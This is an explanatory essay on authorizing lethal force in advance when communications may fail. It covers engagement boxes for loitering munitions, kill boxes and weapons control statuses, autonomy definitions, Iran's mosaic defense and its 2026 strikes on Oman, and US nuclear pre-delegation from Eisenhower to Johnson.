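# Authorizing Lethal Force in Advance When Communications May Fail

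## How force is authorized before an attack

Pre-delegated authority is a commander's permission, given before a situation arises, for a subordinate or weapon to use force without further approval. Armed forces need it most under denied communications, when jamming, distance, terrain or damage prevents reliable contact with a unit or weapon. The permission normally comes with limits on place, time and type of target, and these limits cause most of the difficulty.

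In a hypothetical order, a commander approves the launch of one loitering munition at 22:00. A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that can wait or search over an area before it attacks. This one is authorized to attack air-defense radars inside a square 20 kilometers on a side, between 02:00 and 04:00. Because enemy jamming is heavy, the staff expects the radio link to fail soon after the munition crosses the front. Once it fails, the commander can't receive anything from the munition or send anything to it.

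Commanders also delegate early when they expect too little time to decide during an attack. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 meters per second and appears on radar at 25 kilometers arrives in a little over 80 seconds. The target ship's crew has a working connection to its defensive guns but may be too slow to approve every shot. In the radar order, the staff has four hours to think before the window opens but cannot change the order after that. A clearer display or a faster computer would help the ship's crew but not the commander at 22:00, who needs either a better link or tighter limits. For isolated garrisons, submarines on patrol and missiles beyond radio range, the problem is also mostly lost communications.

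### The parts of an advance authorization

The 20-kilometer square is the engagement box, the 400-square-kilometer area inside which the weapon may attack. The staff draws it from what it knows about likely radar sites, friendly positions and towns. The munition's computer then compares its estimated position with the stored coordinates, so the limit is only as accurate as the navigation, and an enemy who jams radio links can often jam or falsify satellite navigation signals too. The target must also be inside the box, but a seeker that homes on radar emissions measures direction more easily than distance. A munition just inside the northern edge could detect a radar several kilometers outside the box.

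"Air-defense radars" is a target class restriction, a limit on the kinds of object the munition may attack. In software, it becomes a library of images or of signal characteristics, such as frequencies and pulse patterns, and a person has to choose the entries. The restriction leaves undetermined which radar the munition will hit, and what will be next to it, until the munition finds one.

The time window, from 02:00 to 04:00, mainly limits how old the commander's information can get. If the staff knows at 22:00 that friendly troops will stay out of the box until 05:00, an attack at 03:30 is safe for them, but one at 05:30 might not be. Much can still change within the window, because a truck traveling at 40 kilometers per hour crosses the whole box in half an hour.

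A single expendable munition can attack only once. If a commander launches eight and wants no more than three strikes, that limit is much harder to enforce, because munitions that cannot communicate with one another cannot keep a shared count. When communications are denied, the dependable way to limit strikes is to limit the number of munitions launched.

An operator can recall the munition only while the communications link works. Without the link, the munition can still abort the attack under conditions stored on board, such as if its navigation error exceeds a set value, if the radar stops emitting and the aim point becomes uncertain, or if the aim point falls inside a protected zone. But somebody has to foresee each of these conditions. If a column of refugees stops beside the radar at 02:40 with the link down, the attack goes ahead unless the sensors can detect the people and a programmer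 has written a rule for them.

The munition may still have fuel when the permission ends at 04:00, so the order has to specify whether it then flies home, disarms, or crashes at a preset empty spot. The order should also settle what happens to a dive that begins at 03:59. Lost-link behavior, meaning what an uncrewed system is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator, needs its own setting. A drone on an ordinary flight might return to base, but this munition has to carry on because the commander planned for the link to fail. Once the link is lost, nothing on board distinguishes a revoked order from one still in force. A more cautious commander could require the munition to turn back unless it receives a confirming message at, for example, 01:45. That would restore some control, but it would also let the enemy cancel the attack by jamming.

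### Kill boxes and no-fire areas

Armed forces have long given human crews similar permissions. One example is the kill box, a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack ground targets without clearing each strike with the headquarters that set up the box. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to planners in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s, who wanted a quick way to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery.

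*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes the kill boxes of the 1991 Gulf War as map squares 30 nautical miles (about 56 kilometers) long and slightly less wide. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. air planners divided each square into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometers on a side), close to the size of the hypothetical engagement box. Aircraft attacked in a box only while it was "open", and ground forces then kept their artillery fire below an agreed altitude. The first joint manual, in 2005, introduced blue boxes, which permit attacks from the air, and purple boxes, which combine air attacks with artillery fire, usually through altitude limits.

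According to Fillman and DeFore, the whole purpose of a kill box is to communicate coordination that the forces have already completed, so that crews can strike quickly. They recommend that every box appear on the airspace control order, the shared document that tells all units who may use which airspace. In the opening phase of past large operations, staffs may have updated that order up to 12 times a day, or once every two hours on average. A kill box can therefore change about as often as the radar order expires, provided that the update reaches the crews. Enforcement depends on people working from the same current document, which has been less reliable than the manuals implied. A review in 2020 found that the air command software in use had no code for a kill box, so units had been relying on local workarounds. A test the following year confirmed that staffs still had to track each box's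 status by hand.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) classifies kill boxes as permissive measures, which ease attacks, and no-fire areas as restrictive measures, which protect. Nobody may fire into a no-fire area without approval from the headquarters that set it, except in some cases of self-defense. Planners are supposed to build these areas from the no-strike list, the register of sites that forces may not target, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that failing to do so can kill civilians. In the manual's sample map markings, a free-fire area can run from 08:00 to 16:00 on a single day, while the no-fire area has a start time but no end time. This difference is sensible because a prohibition that lapses by mistake can lead to deaths, whereas a mistakenly lapsed permission lets a target escape.

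A permissive area also does not authorize attacks on everything inside it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that drawing a coordinated fire line, a related measure beyond which artillery may fire without further coordination, "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to every shot. Crews who hunt for unplanned targets still have to identify them positively, and in some instances a single aircrew carries out every step from finding the target to authorizing the strike. The hypothetical munition also has a box, but it has no crew to identify targets.

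### Rules of engagement and weapons control

Rules of engagement are directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. Air defense has the most compact version. The U.S. Army's short-range air defense manual of July 2022 lists three weapons control statuses, which a commander declares for a particular area and time:

- **Weapons hold:** units fire only in self-defense or on the order of a proper higher authority.
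- **Weapons tight:** units fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the current rules. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons free:** units may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

Under "tight", an aircraft may be attacked only if it is identified as hostile, while under "free" it may be attacked unless it is identified as friendly. An unknown aircraft is therefore a permitted target only under "free". The radar order involves the same choice, though its wording obscures this. A munition that attacks only signals matching a listed enemy radar operates "tight". One that attacks any radar that doesn't match a friendly one operates "free" and could attack a weather radar.

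Authority over these statuses can be delegated far down the chain of command. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a nonbinding doctrine advisory, recommends delegating air defense authorities to the lowest practical level, and the U.S. Army allows the leader of a single air defense team to hold authority to engage. When an Army firing unit has lost voice, data link and chat with higher headquarters, it makes its own decisions under the latest published rules of engagement. The Army manual calls this "autonomous" operation, using the term for a unit of soldiers.

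Two of the Army's fire control orders are relevant to recall. "Cease fire" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires crews to stop missiles in flight from intercepting, if that is technically possible. It usually isn't possible when jamming cuts off communication with the munition, so in practice a "hold fire" order can then only prevent further shots.

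### Degrees of weapon autonomy

Governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most widely used terms come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type that lets a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track those targets, time the shot and home in without help, so many fire-and-forget missiles qualify.

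The boundary depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. The radar order permits attack on a class, so it makes the munition an autonomous weapon. The same munition could have been semi-autonomous if the commander had instead selected the three radars of one battery that a drone photographed at 21:00, provided it was set up to engage only those three.

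The scope of an authorization can also become unclear after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, even if they stay inside the assigned area. President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the wording may change.

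Academic and public debate more often refers to a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop its attacks once the weapon is active. Just Security roughly equates the first with the semi-autonomous category and the second with the operator-supervised one. The match is loose, particularly when links fail. A supervised weapon that loses its link keeps its official category but no longer has a human on the loop.

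### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The people who plan and order any attack have three duties under the law of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified, sets them out in their standard form. States that are not party to the treaty accept the core of all three as customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Under the radar order, meeting this requirement depends largely on the signal library. If an airport's civilian radar is similar enough to a military one to match an entry, the library already contains the error at launch.

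Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander can make that comparison for one known radar in an empty field. If the authorization covers any radar within 400 square kilometers, the commander has to consider the worst place where one might stand, perhaps the courtyard of an apartment block, and either accept an attack there or exclude that place from the authorized area.

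Taking precautions in attack means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is the hardest to fulfil when the link fails, because the commander no longer receives the facts that would trigger it and could not act on them anyway. The commander therefore has to take the precautions earlier, at 22:00, by setting a smaller box, a shorter window, or no-fire circles around the hospital and the apartment blocks. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether judgment exercised that early is enough.

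## Commanders cut off from headquarters: mission command and Iran in 2026

Armies gave advance authority to people long before they gave it to weapons, and many do so through mission command. The commander issues a mission-type order, which tells subordinates what to achieve and why but lets them decide most of the method. The order contains the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits.

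### Orders for a lost connection

On October 9, 1805, twelve days before the Battle of Trafalgar, Horatio Nelson wrote a memorandum explaining his plan in advance, because admirals directed battles with signal flags and gun smoke soon hid them. The British would break through the French and Spanish line and overwhelm its center and rear before the leading ships could turn back to help. Cuthbert Collingwood, the second-in-command, would have full control of his own line of ships. For captains who could no longer see or understand the signals, Nelson added that "no captain can do very wrong" if he placed his ship alongside an enemy's.

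That last instruction works like a target class restriction, since it permits an attack on any enemy ship without naming specific ones. Nelson could reasonably give such a broad instruction because his captains could recognize an enemy warship fairly well and there were few bystanders in the open sea off Cape Trafalgar.

The Prussian army turned the practice into a system during the nineteenth century, after Napoleon beat its rigidly directed forces at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857 to 1888, commanded armies too large and spread out for one headquarters to direct in detail. He taught that an order should contain only what subordinates could not decide for themselves. German officers later called this Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics". People often summarize it as decentralized execution, but *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence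 On The Military Decision-Making Process* calls that description rather empty, because even the Russian approach to command decentralizes execution. Under Auftragstaktik, headquarters decides only the intent.

ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's 2019 manual on mission command, bases the method on seven principles. As War on the Rocks lists them, the unit needs competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation, and its commander supplies the intent and a mission-type order. Subordinates then use disciplined initiative, which means acting within the intent, without asking first, when the order no longer fits the situation. The seventh principle is to accept risk, including the risk that a subordinate will make a mistake. A commander can write down the intent and the order the evening before an attack, but competence, trust and much of the shared understanding have to exist already,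 from training together.

Suppose a captain is ordered to seize a road bridge by 06:00 so that a brigade can cross the river before noon. The order also includes the commander's intent, which is to get the brigade's vehicles across and keep the town downstream intact. At 05:30, with the radios jammed, the captain finds the bridge destroyed. An order that mentioned only the bridge would then be useless, but because the captain knows its purpose, the company can look for another crossing and secure a ford 2 kilometers upstream. The captain rules out a ferry landing in the town, which would also get the brigade across, because fighting there would wreck the town.

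Knowing the purpose doesn't remove the other limits. The rules of engagement still apply at the ford, and friendly artillery may be about to shell it, so the captain sends a runner to headquarters. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that the more likely a unit is to lose communications, the more responsibility its commander has to state the intent clearly.

### Iran's mosaic defense

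Iran made nationwide plans for losing its military headquarters. In 2005 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is separate from the regular army, protects the political system and controls the country's ballistic missiles, announced a "mosaic defense." According to Connell's *Iran's Military Doctrine*, the plan's lead author was General Mohammad Jafari, who then ran the Guards' strategy center and later commanded the whole force. The Guards reorganized into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and 30 for the provinces. Local commanders got more latitude, and an attacker could no longer paralyze the force by destroying a few headquarters. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards at the policy organization United Against Nuclear Iran, told Reuters (2026) that the idea came from watching Iraqi forces collapse in 2003.

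The original plan was designed to resist a land invasion. Connell describes provincial Guards units and the Basij, a volunteer militia, waging an insurgency against an army that had entered Iran. An officer who fights that way attacks foreign troops on Iranian soil, so their location helps a great deal in identifying them as targets. But firing drones across the Persian Gulf requires someone to choose a country and a place in it. Mohan (2026), in *Mosaic Defence*, says each provincial command has its own missiles and drones, and the authority to use them on general instructions. Connell, writing in 2010, discussed the missile force separately and did not assign it to the provinces. He warned, however, that decentralizing the Guards could cause unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf.

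Iran seems to have made little use of the mosaic plan in its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. Israeli strikes killed senior commanders on the first day, and the disruption delayed Iran's first retaliation, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026). Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, argue that Iran put the plan into effect only in the next war, partly because of that experience.

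The next war began on February 28, 2026, when U.S. and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and the Guards' commander, Mohammad Pakpour. Reuters reported that the Guards had by then delegated authority far down the ranks, giving mid-ranking officers the power to attack neighboring states. A deputy defense minister said every figure in the command structure had named successors across three ranks.

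### The strikes on Oman

Oman was an odd country for Iran to attack, because it had recently carried messages between Iran and the United States in their nuclear talks. On the morning of March 1, two drones reached the port of Duqm, on Oman's Arabian Sea coast. One hit a mobile housing unit and injured a foreign worker, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks without damaging them. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, attributes these details to an Omani security source in its record *IROM260301e* (2026) and lists Iran's military as the suspected attacker.

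The *Skylight*, a tanker under U.S. sanctions, was also hit that day about 5 nautical miles (9 kilometers) off Oman's Musandam peninsula. Reuters' *US-sanctioned oil tanker hit off Oman coast* (2026) reported that four people were injured and 20 crew were evacuated. Omani officials did not specify the weapon. The Guards claimed on March 1 to have struck three tankers linked to the United States and Britain, but that description does not fit the *Skylight* well.

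Asked about the attacks in an Al Jazeera interview the same day, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said, "What happened in Oman was not our choice" (Arab Times, *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026). He said the government had already told the armed forces to choose their targets carefully. He added that Iran's military units were "in fact independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

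Iran's account changed within two days. On March 3, drones attacked Duqm again, targeting a fuel tank, according to Omani state media cited in Ada Derana's *Commercial port in Oman targeted in drone attack* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026) reported that the Armed Forces General Staff then denied that Iran had struck Omani territory or ports at all. This contradicted Araghchi, who had made excuses for an attack there.

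President Masoud Pezeshkian returned to an account similar to Araghchi's on March 7, when he apologized to neighboring countries. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports his explanation that the forces had been operating under a kind of "fire at will" authority after losing their commanders. A three-man leadership council had now told them to stop attacking neighbors unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. He later softened the apology, and The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* quotes him describing it as an expression of concern for people distressed by the conflict.

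The council was trying to recall an authority already in use, and its order had mixed results at best. Missiles and drones were still flying toward Gulf states as the president's message went out, according to the Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). Four days later, drones damaged fuel tanks at Salalah, another Omani port. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs blamed Iran in *UAE Condemns Unprovoked Iranian Drone Attack on Salalah Port in Oman* (2026). Iran's central military headquarters blamed the United States and Israel and promised an investigation, according to Madhyamam's *Iran denies attacking Oman, blames US-Israel 'false flag'*.

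On March 28, after Oman reported two more drones at Salalah, the same headquarters said its forces had targeted a U.S. logistics ship well away from the port, according to a news post collected by Airwars (2026). So the order may have reached some units late or not at all, or commanders may have interpreted its exception broadly. If the denials are true, Iran didn't carry out the March 11 attack at all. A government that delegates nuclear launch authority would have the same difficulty revoking it.

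### Were the units really on their own?

Araghchi had good reasons to exaggerate the units' independence. The Arab Times report noted that his comments could serve as an excuse and could ease tensions with angry Gulf neighbors. They also conflicted with his March 1 social media post, quoted in The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026), which boasted that decentralized mosaic defense let Iran decide when and how the war would end. Iran's government would struggle to decide that if it could not reach its own drone units.

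The scale of the first attacks also suggests central direction. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones toward the United Arab Emirates on February 28 alone, and targeted Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (Middle East Forum, 2026) argues that this pattern points to a planned regional operation and makes the president's account of leaderless forces hard to believe. *The Next 72 Hours in Iran* (Kasapoğlu, 2026) likewise treats the continuing long-range salvos as a sign that command had survived. A security official told Reuters that the Guards' new commander, Ahmad Vahidi, attended every high-level meeting.

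Other evidence supports Araghchi. The Institute for the Study of War counted at least 20 missile barrages against Israel on February 28 but only four in roughly the next 24 hours, and judged that Iranian units might be struggling to coordinate large attacks. It also cited unnamed sources who said that parts of the chain of command had broken down and that some commanders had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of strikes. But U.S. and Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers at the same time, which could also explain the drop.

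Local commanders were probably only partly cut off. In the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research organization, said that they had a good sense of what to do without orders but still needed some command infrastructure. He suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones or even messengers. An order to stop can travel that way, but slowly. If Tehran sent its warning about targets after the war began, it could still reach at least some of the units.

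The large opening salvos are strong evidence of planning but much weaker evidence that commanders were directing the fire as it happened. A staff can assign targets weeks ahead and tell crews to fire if they lose contact with headquarters. The figures therefore seriously weaken Pezeshkian's claim that the forces acted on their own initiative, but they fit fairly well with Araghchi's narrower claim about general instructions.

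The attack on Oman is harder to explain, because Iran has not published those instructions. Duqm has some military value because the U.S. Navy has had regular access to the port since 2019 and the port can take ships that carry military vehicles, as the Institute for the Study of War noted. An instruction to attack ports that serve U.S. forces would have covered Duqm. In that case, the drone unit followed its orders, and whoever described the target class forgot to exclude Oman or decided not to. If the instructions excluded Oman, the unit disobeyed or made a mistake. Experts in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* raised navigation errors as one risk of decentralized war. A deliberate attack that the foreign ministry wanted to disown would also fit the phrase "not our choice".

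Iran most likely planned the regional campaign centrally, delegated many of the launches, and set limits too loose to exclude Oman, though the part about Oman is a guess. Even if Araghchi's account is entirely true, Iran is still responsible, because people in the government or the Guards wrote the general instructions and chose who could act on them. Under a customary rule that goes back to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is also responsible for everything its armed forces do, even against orders.

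It is also unclear how much of this was mission command. Mohan notes that analysts have compared mosaic defense to Auftragstaktik, but finds no strong public evidence that Iran rehearsed the full system of 31 commands before 2026. Without rehearsal, officers in different provinces may have had little shared understanding of the campaign's purpose. An officer who has only a list of approved targets has authority delegated in advance but little knowledge of the commander's intent, and is in a position closer to that of a programmed munition.

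### Encoding intent for machines

Human delegates can still do things that no munition can. For example, an officer at an Iranian launch site who finds the Omani port of Duqm on the target list might know from the news that Oman is carrying messages to Washington, conclude that an attack would hurt Iran, and wait. If the order is to hit the workers' housing deliberately, the officer has a duty to refuse, because since the Nuremberg trials international law has not accepted superior orders as an excuse for a plainly criminal act. A court can later punish an officer who fires anyway, and knowing this may make the officer more careful.

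These abilities don't guarantee restraint. If Araghchi's account is right, officers who had all of them launched drones at Duqm. They may have been angry about their dead commanders, and because they were cut off, they would not have heard the news most likely to change their minds. A machine should therefore be compared with officers as they behave under bombardment, and some of them will do worse than a simple rule.

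Several writers want to give uncrewed systems a version of commander's intent. Corbett (2025), in *Commander's Intent for Machines*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, starts from the jamming of drones in Ukraine. In U.S. Army doctrine, the intent includes "key tasks", the significant activities a force must perform to reach the end state. Corbett singles out key tasks because they are the part of the intent that programmers can most easily turn into machine instructions.

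In his example, a ground unit launches small drones to find high-priority enemy equipment, and jamming soon cuts them off. Each drone reverts to its stored tasks and flies to a series of preselected areas, where its software compares the camera image with a list of targets. When it finds a match, the drone estimates the target's coordinates. It then flies back toward where it lost contact, and on toward its operator, until the link returns. The drone reports the location, and people decide whether to fire artillery at the target. The drone then receives the same intent again or a new one.

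This is a sensible design for reconnaissance, and a person still decides whether to attack. But the drone is given only part of what the Army means by intent. The captain at the river used the purpose of the order to replace a task that had become impossible. When the link fails, Corbett's drone falls back on its assigned tasks and can't work out new ones, because it has no purpose to work from. If the enemy equipment has moved to a wood outside the preselected areas, the drone still searches those areas in sequence. Corbett considers specific, closed tasks an advantage because they ease the ethical worries and keep people involved. He also acknowledges that a drone's key task could be to destroy a target, and that using lethal force without explicit human approval is still debated.

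Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), a 2026 proposal, would translate a commander's authority into constraints, weighting functions and control settings that respond to context and stay in force throughout a mission (Breaking Defense, 2026). A National Defense University abstract, *Synthesized Command & Control*, presents this as a way to preserve human authority without relying on occasional human intervention.

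A weighting function assigns numbers to things the commander cares about, so that software can weigh them against each other. In a made-up example, an enemy radar is worth 6 points, the software subtracts 2 for each civilian that its sensors detect, and the weapon attacks if the total is above zero. If the sensors detect two civilians beside the radar, the score is 2 and the weapon attacks, but if they detect three, the score is zero and it doesn't. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but a person still chose the numbers before launch. Civilians whom the sensors miss don't lower the score, and neither does a ceasefire announced after the link failed.

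Encoded limits do have one clear advantage over human delegates. If Iran's planners had stored Oman's borders as a no-attack zone in every drone, and the navigation had worked, a furious or confused officer could not have hit Duqm without first changing the software. Written rules are good at enforcing limits set in advance, but mission command exists largely for situations that nobody foresaw.

More capable software might narrow this gap. Corbett cites research in which language-processing programs extract tasks from written intent. A future drone might process the whole order, including its purpose, and find the ford by itself. Its commander would then have to predict how the drone would act on that purpose. Commanders learn to predict captains by working with them for years. Engineers can test a drone in far more trials than any captain gets, but mostly in situations they have imagined.

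After a wrongful attack by a drone, engineers can correct its software, but a court can punish only the people who built, approved or launched it. The court could reasonably convict a commander who left a known hospital off the list of protected places. If no careful person would have foreseen the situation that caused the harm, the court might find nobody guilty.

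## Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

Iran's provincial commanders had advance permission to use conventional missiles and drones. From 1956, a few American generals and admirals had similar permission to use nuclear weapons, because a surprise attack might kill the president or cut communications with the forces. Historians had little proof of this until 1998, when the National Security Archive, a research institute, published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, based on papers it had persuaded the government to declassify. Censors still withhold much of the text in those papers.

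### Eisenhower's authorizations

The United States first granted advance authority to use nuclear weapons for air defense. In 1955 a scientific panel urged the country to build nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and warned that they would need "a doctrine of instant use", according to *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman 2026). An exercise that June exposed serious delays in communications among senior officials. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) recounts that in February 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to imagine an officer whose radar showed a group of bombers about to attack, and said the officer would surely use every weapon at hand. That April he authorized the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, and by the end of the year five senior commanders had received the order.

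Those weapons would have exploded in the air, mostly over North America. The authorization that Eisenhower approved on May 22, 1957 went much further. It added defense against attack from the sea, defense of U.S. forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the council's executive secretary. An earlier draft, reproduced in the President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the sizes and numbers of weapons and the military targets that were necessary, and required them to report to the president immediately. The authority could extend no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. The new permissions could not take effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, which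 took until late 1959.

One difficulty was the meaning of "attack". The 1958 draft defined it as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major U.S. forces, such as a submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. If nobody could identify a submarine or aircraft that joined an attack, the commander could assume that it belonged to the "Sino-Soviet bloc", meaning the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Lay asked whether the attacker might instead be a Middle Eastern country. He also noticed that commanders could strike attacking forces inside the bloc's territory, and he warned that with long-range weapons such defense might amount to retaliation.

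Eisenhower had similar doubts. In December 1958, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would suddenly decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He cited Japan's 1937 sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* in China as the sort of incident he did not want to grow into a major war. Officials told him that commanders could pursue attackers into any territory except the Soviet Union, which they could enter only if the United States itself had come under attack. He kept the document for further study.

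### The 1959 conditions

Each commander received the finished instructions separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* went to the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles. That commander could use nuclear weapons only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. The commander could retaliate for a strike on the United States only after also confirming through approved procedures that a nuclear attack had happened, and only if unable to reach the Joint Chiefs. The target was the enemy "identified as responsible for the attack". The permission lasted only until someone could contact the president or a successor again.

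The hypothetical radar munition's permission ends at 04:00 even if nobody can reach it. The general's permission had no time window, which made sense because nobody knew when a war would start. But ending it depended on a commander who kept trying to call, and on the same communications whose failure had brought the permission into force.

Atlantic Command had a looser test for whether an attack had happened. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to identify every possible means of communication ahead of time and to try them all. After establishing that communications were impossible, the commander could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States." The censored passages may contain other checks. On its face, though, the rule treats a loss of communications as evidence of war, even though equipment failure can also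 cut communications. On November 24, 1961, an overheated motor at a telephone relay station in Colorado simultaneously cut Strategic Air Command's lines to the air defense headquarters and to the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. Bomber crews prepared to take off until a B-52 flying near Thule reported that the base was intact.

The Atlantic commander also had to warn bomber crews that they might receive a recall order before reaching their targets, whereas missiles could not be recalled after launch.

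Eisenhower wrote parts of the text himself and asked Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defense, to brief the commanders so that they would be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" (Feaver and Geers, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*). In mission command terms, he wanted them to understand his intent as well as the rules.

### Johnson and "Furtherance"

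President John F. Kennedy left the instructions in force. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He nevertheless recommended an updated version of the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, in March 1964. President Lyndon Johnson approved it, understanding it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

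Bundy summarized the rules in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964):

| Situation | Contact with the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the U.S. from air or space | Not required if the delay would make defense impossible | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the U.S. from the sea | Not required if the delay would make defense impossible | Military targets in the air or at sea |
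| Nuclear attack on the U.S., for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major U.S. forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where a nuclear explosion would kill the fewest civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to hit only military forces was much less serious. The authority in the fourth row was probably the most dangerous. A crisis over Berlin was a likely way for a war to begin, and the clause about preserving the command let a general who was losing a battle stop trying to call for approval.

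The public did not know about this advance authority. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, raised the subject, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record, according to the National Security Archive.

Retaliation was also broader than Bundy's summary suggests. Under the March 1964 instructions, commanders could act alone after a Soviet surprise attack if they had confirmed nuclear detonations on U.S. territory and could not reach the president or a successor. They could then attack every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia (National Security Archive, 2018). The main U.S. war plan already allowed the president to withhold strikes on China, Romania and some other countries, so a general acting in the president's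 place would have had fewer choices. This is hard to reconcile with the 1959 wording about the enemy responsible, and the released papers don't resolve the apparent conflict.

Johnson changed the policy on October 15, 1968, three months before he left office. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record that Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed three changes the day before. First, commanders could respond against the Soviet Union or China rather than automatically against both, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental. Second, they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Third, two documents would replace the existing one, with the second serving as a reference guide to nuclear agreements with other countries. "This was dangerous," national security adviser Walt Rostow said of the old arrangement. Burr (2012), in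 *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that the available documents never define a "limited response". Such a response may still have been large, because the smallest option in the war plan in 1969 used about 1,750 weapons.

According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders, all three- or four-star officers, held these powers between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. It is less clear whether they would have kept to the terms. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which nothing in the released instructions permits.

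### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, examined this history in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), which gave the always/never dilemma its name. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without such an order. Pre-delegation helps with the first goal because an enemy can no longer disable the arsenal by killing the president, and so has less reason to try. It undermines the second because more people can start a nuclear war, through disobedience or an honest mistake. Feaver calls arrangements that favor the first goal delegative and those that favor the second assertive. War on the Rocks notes that states have moved back and forth between the two.

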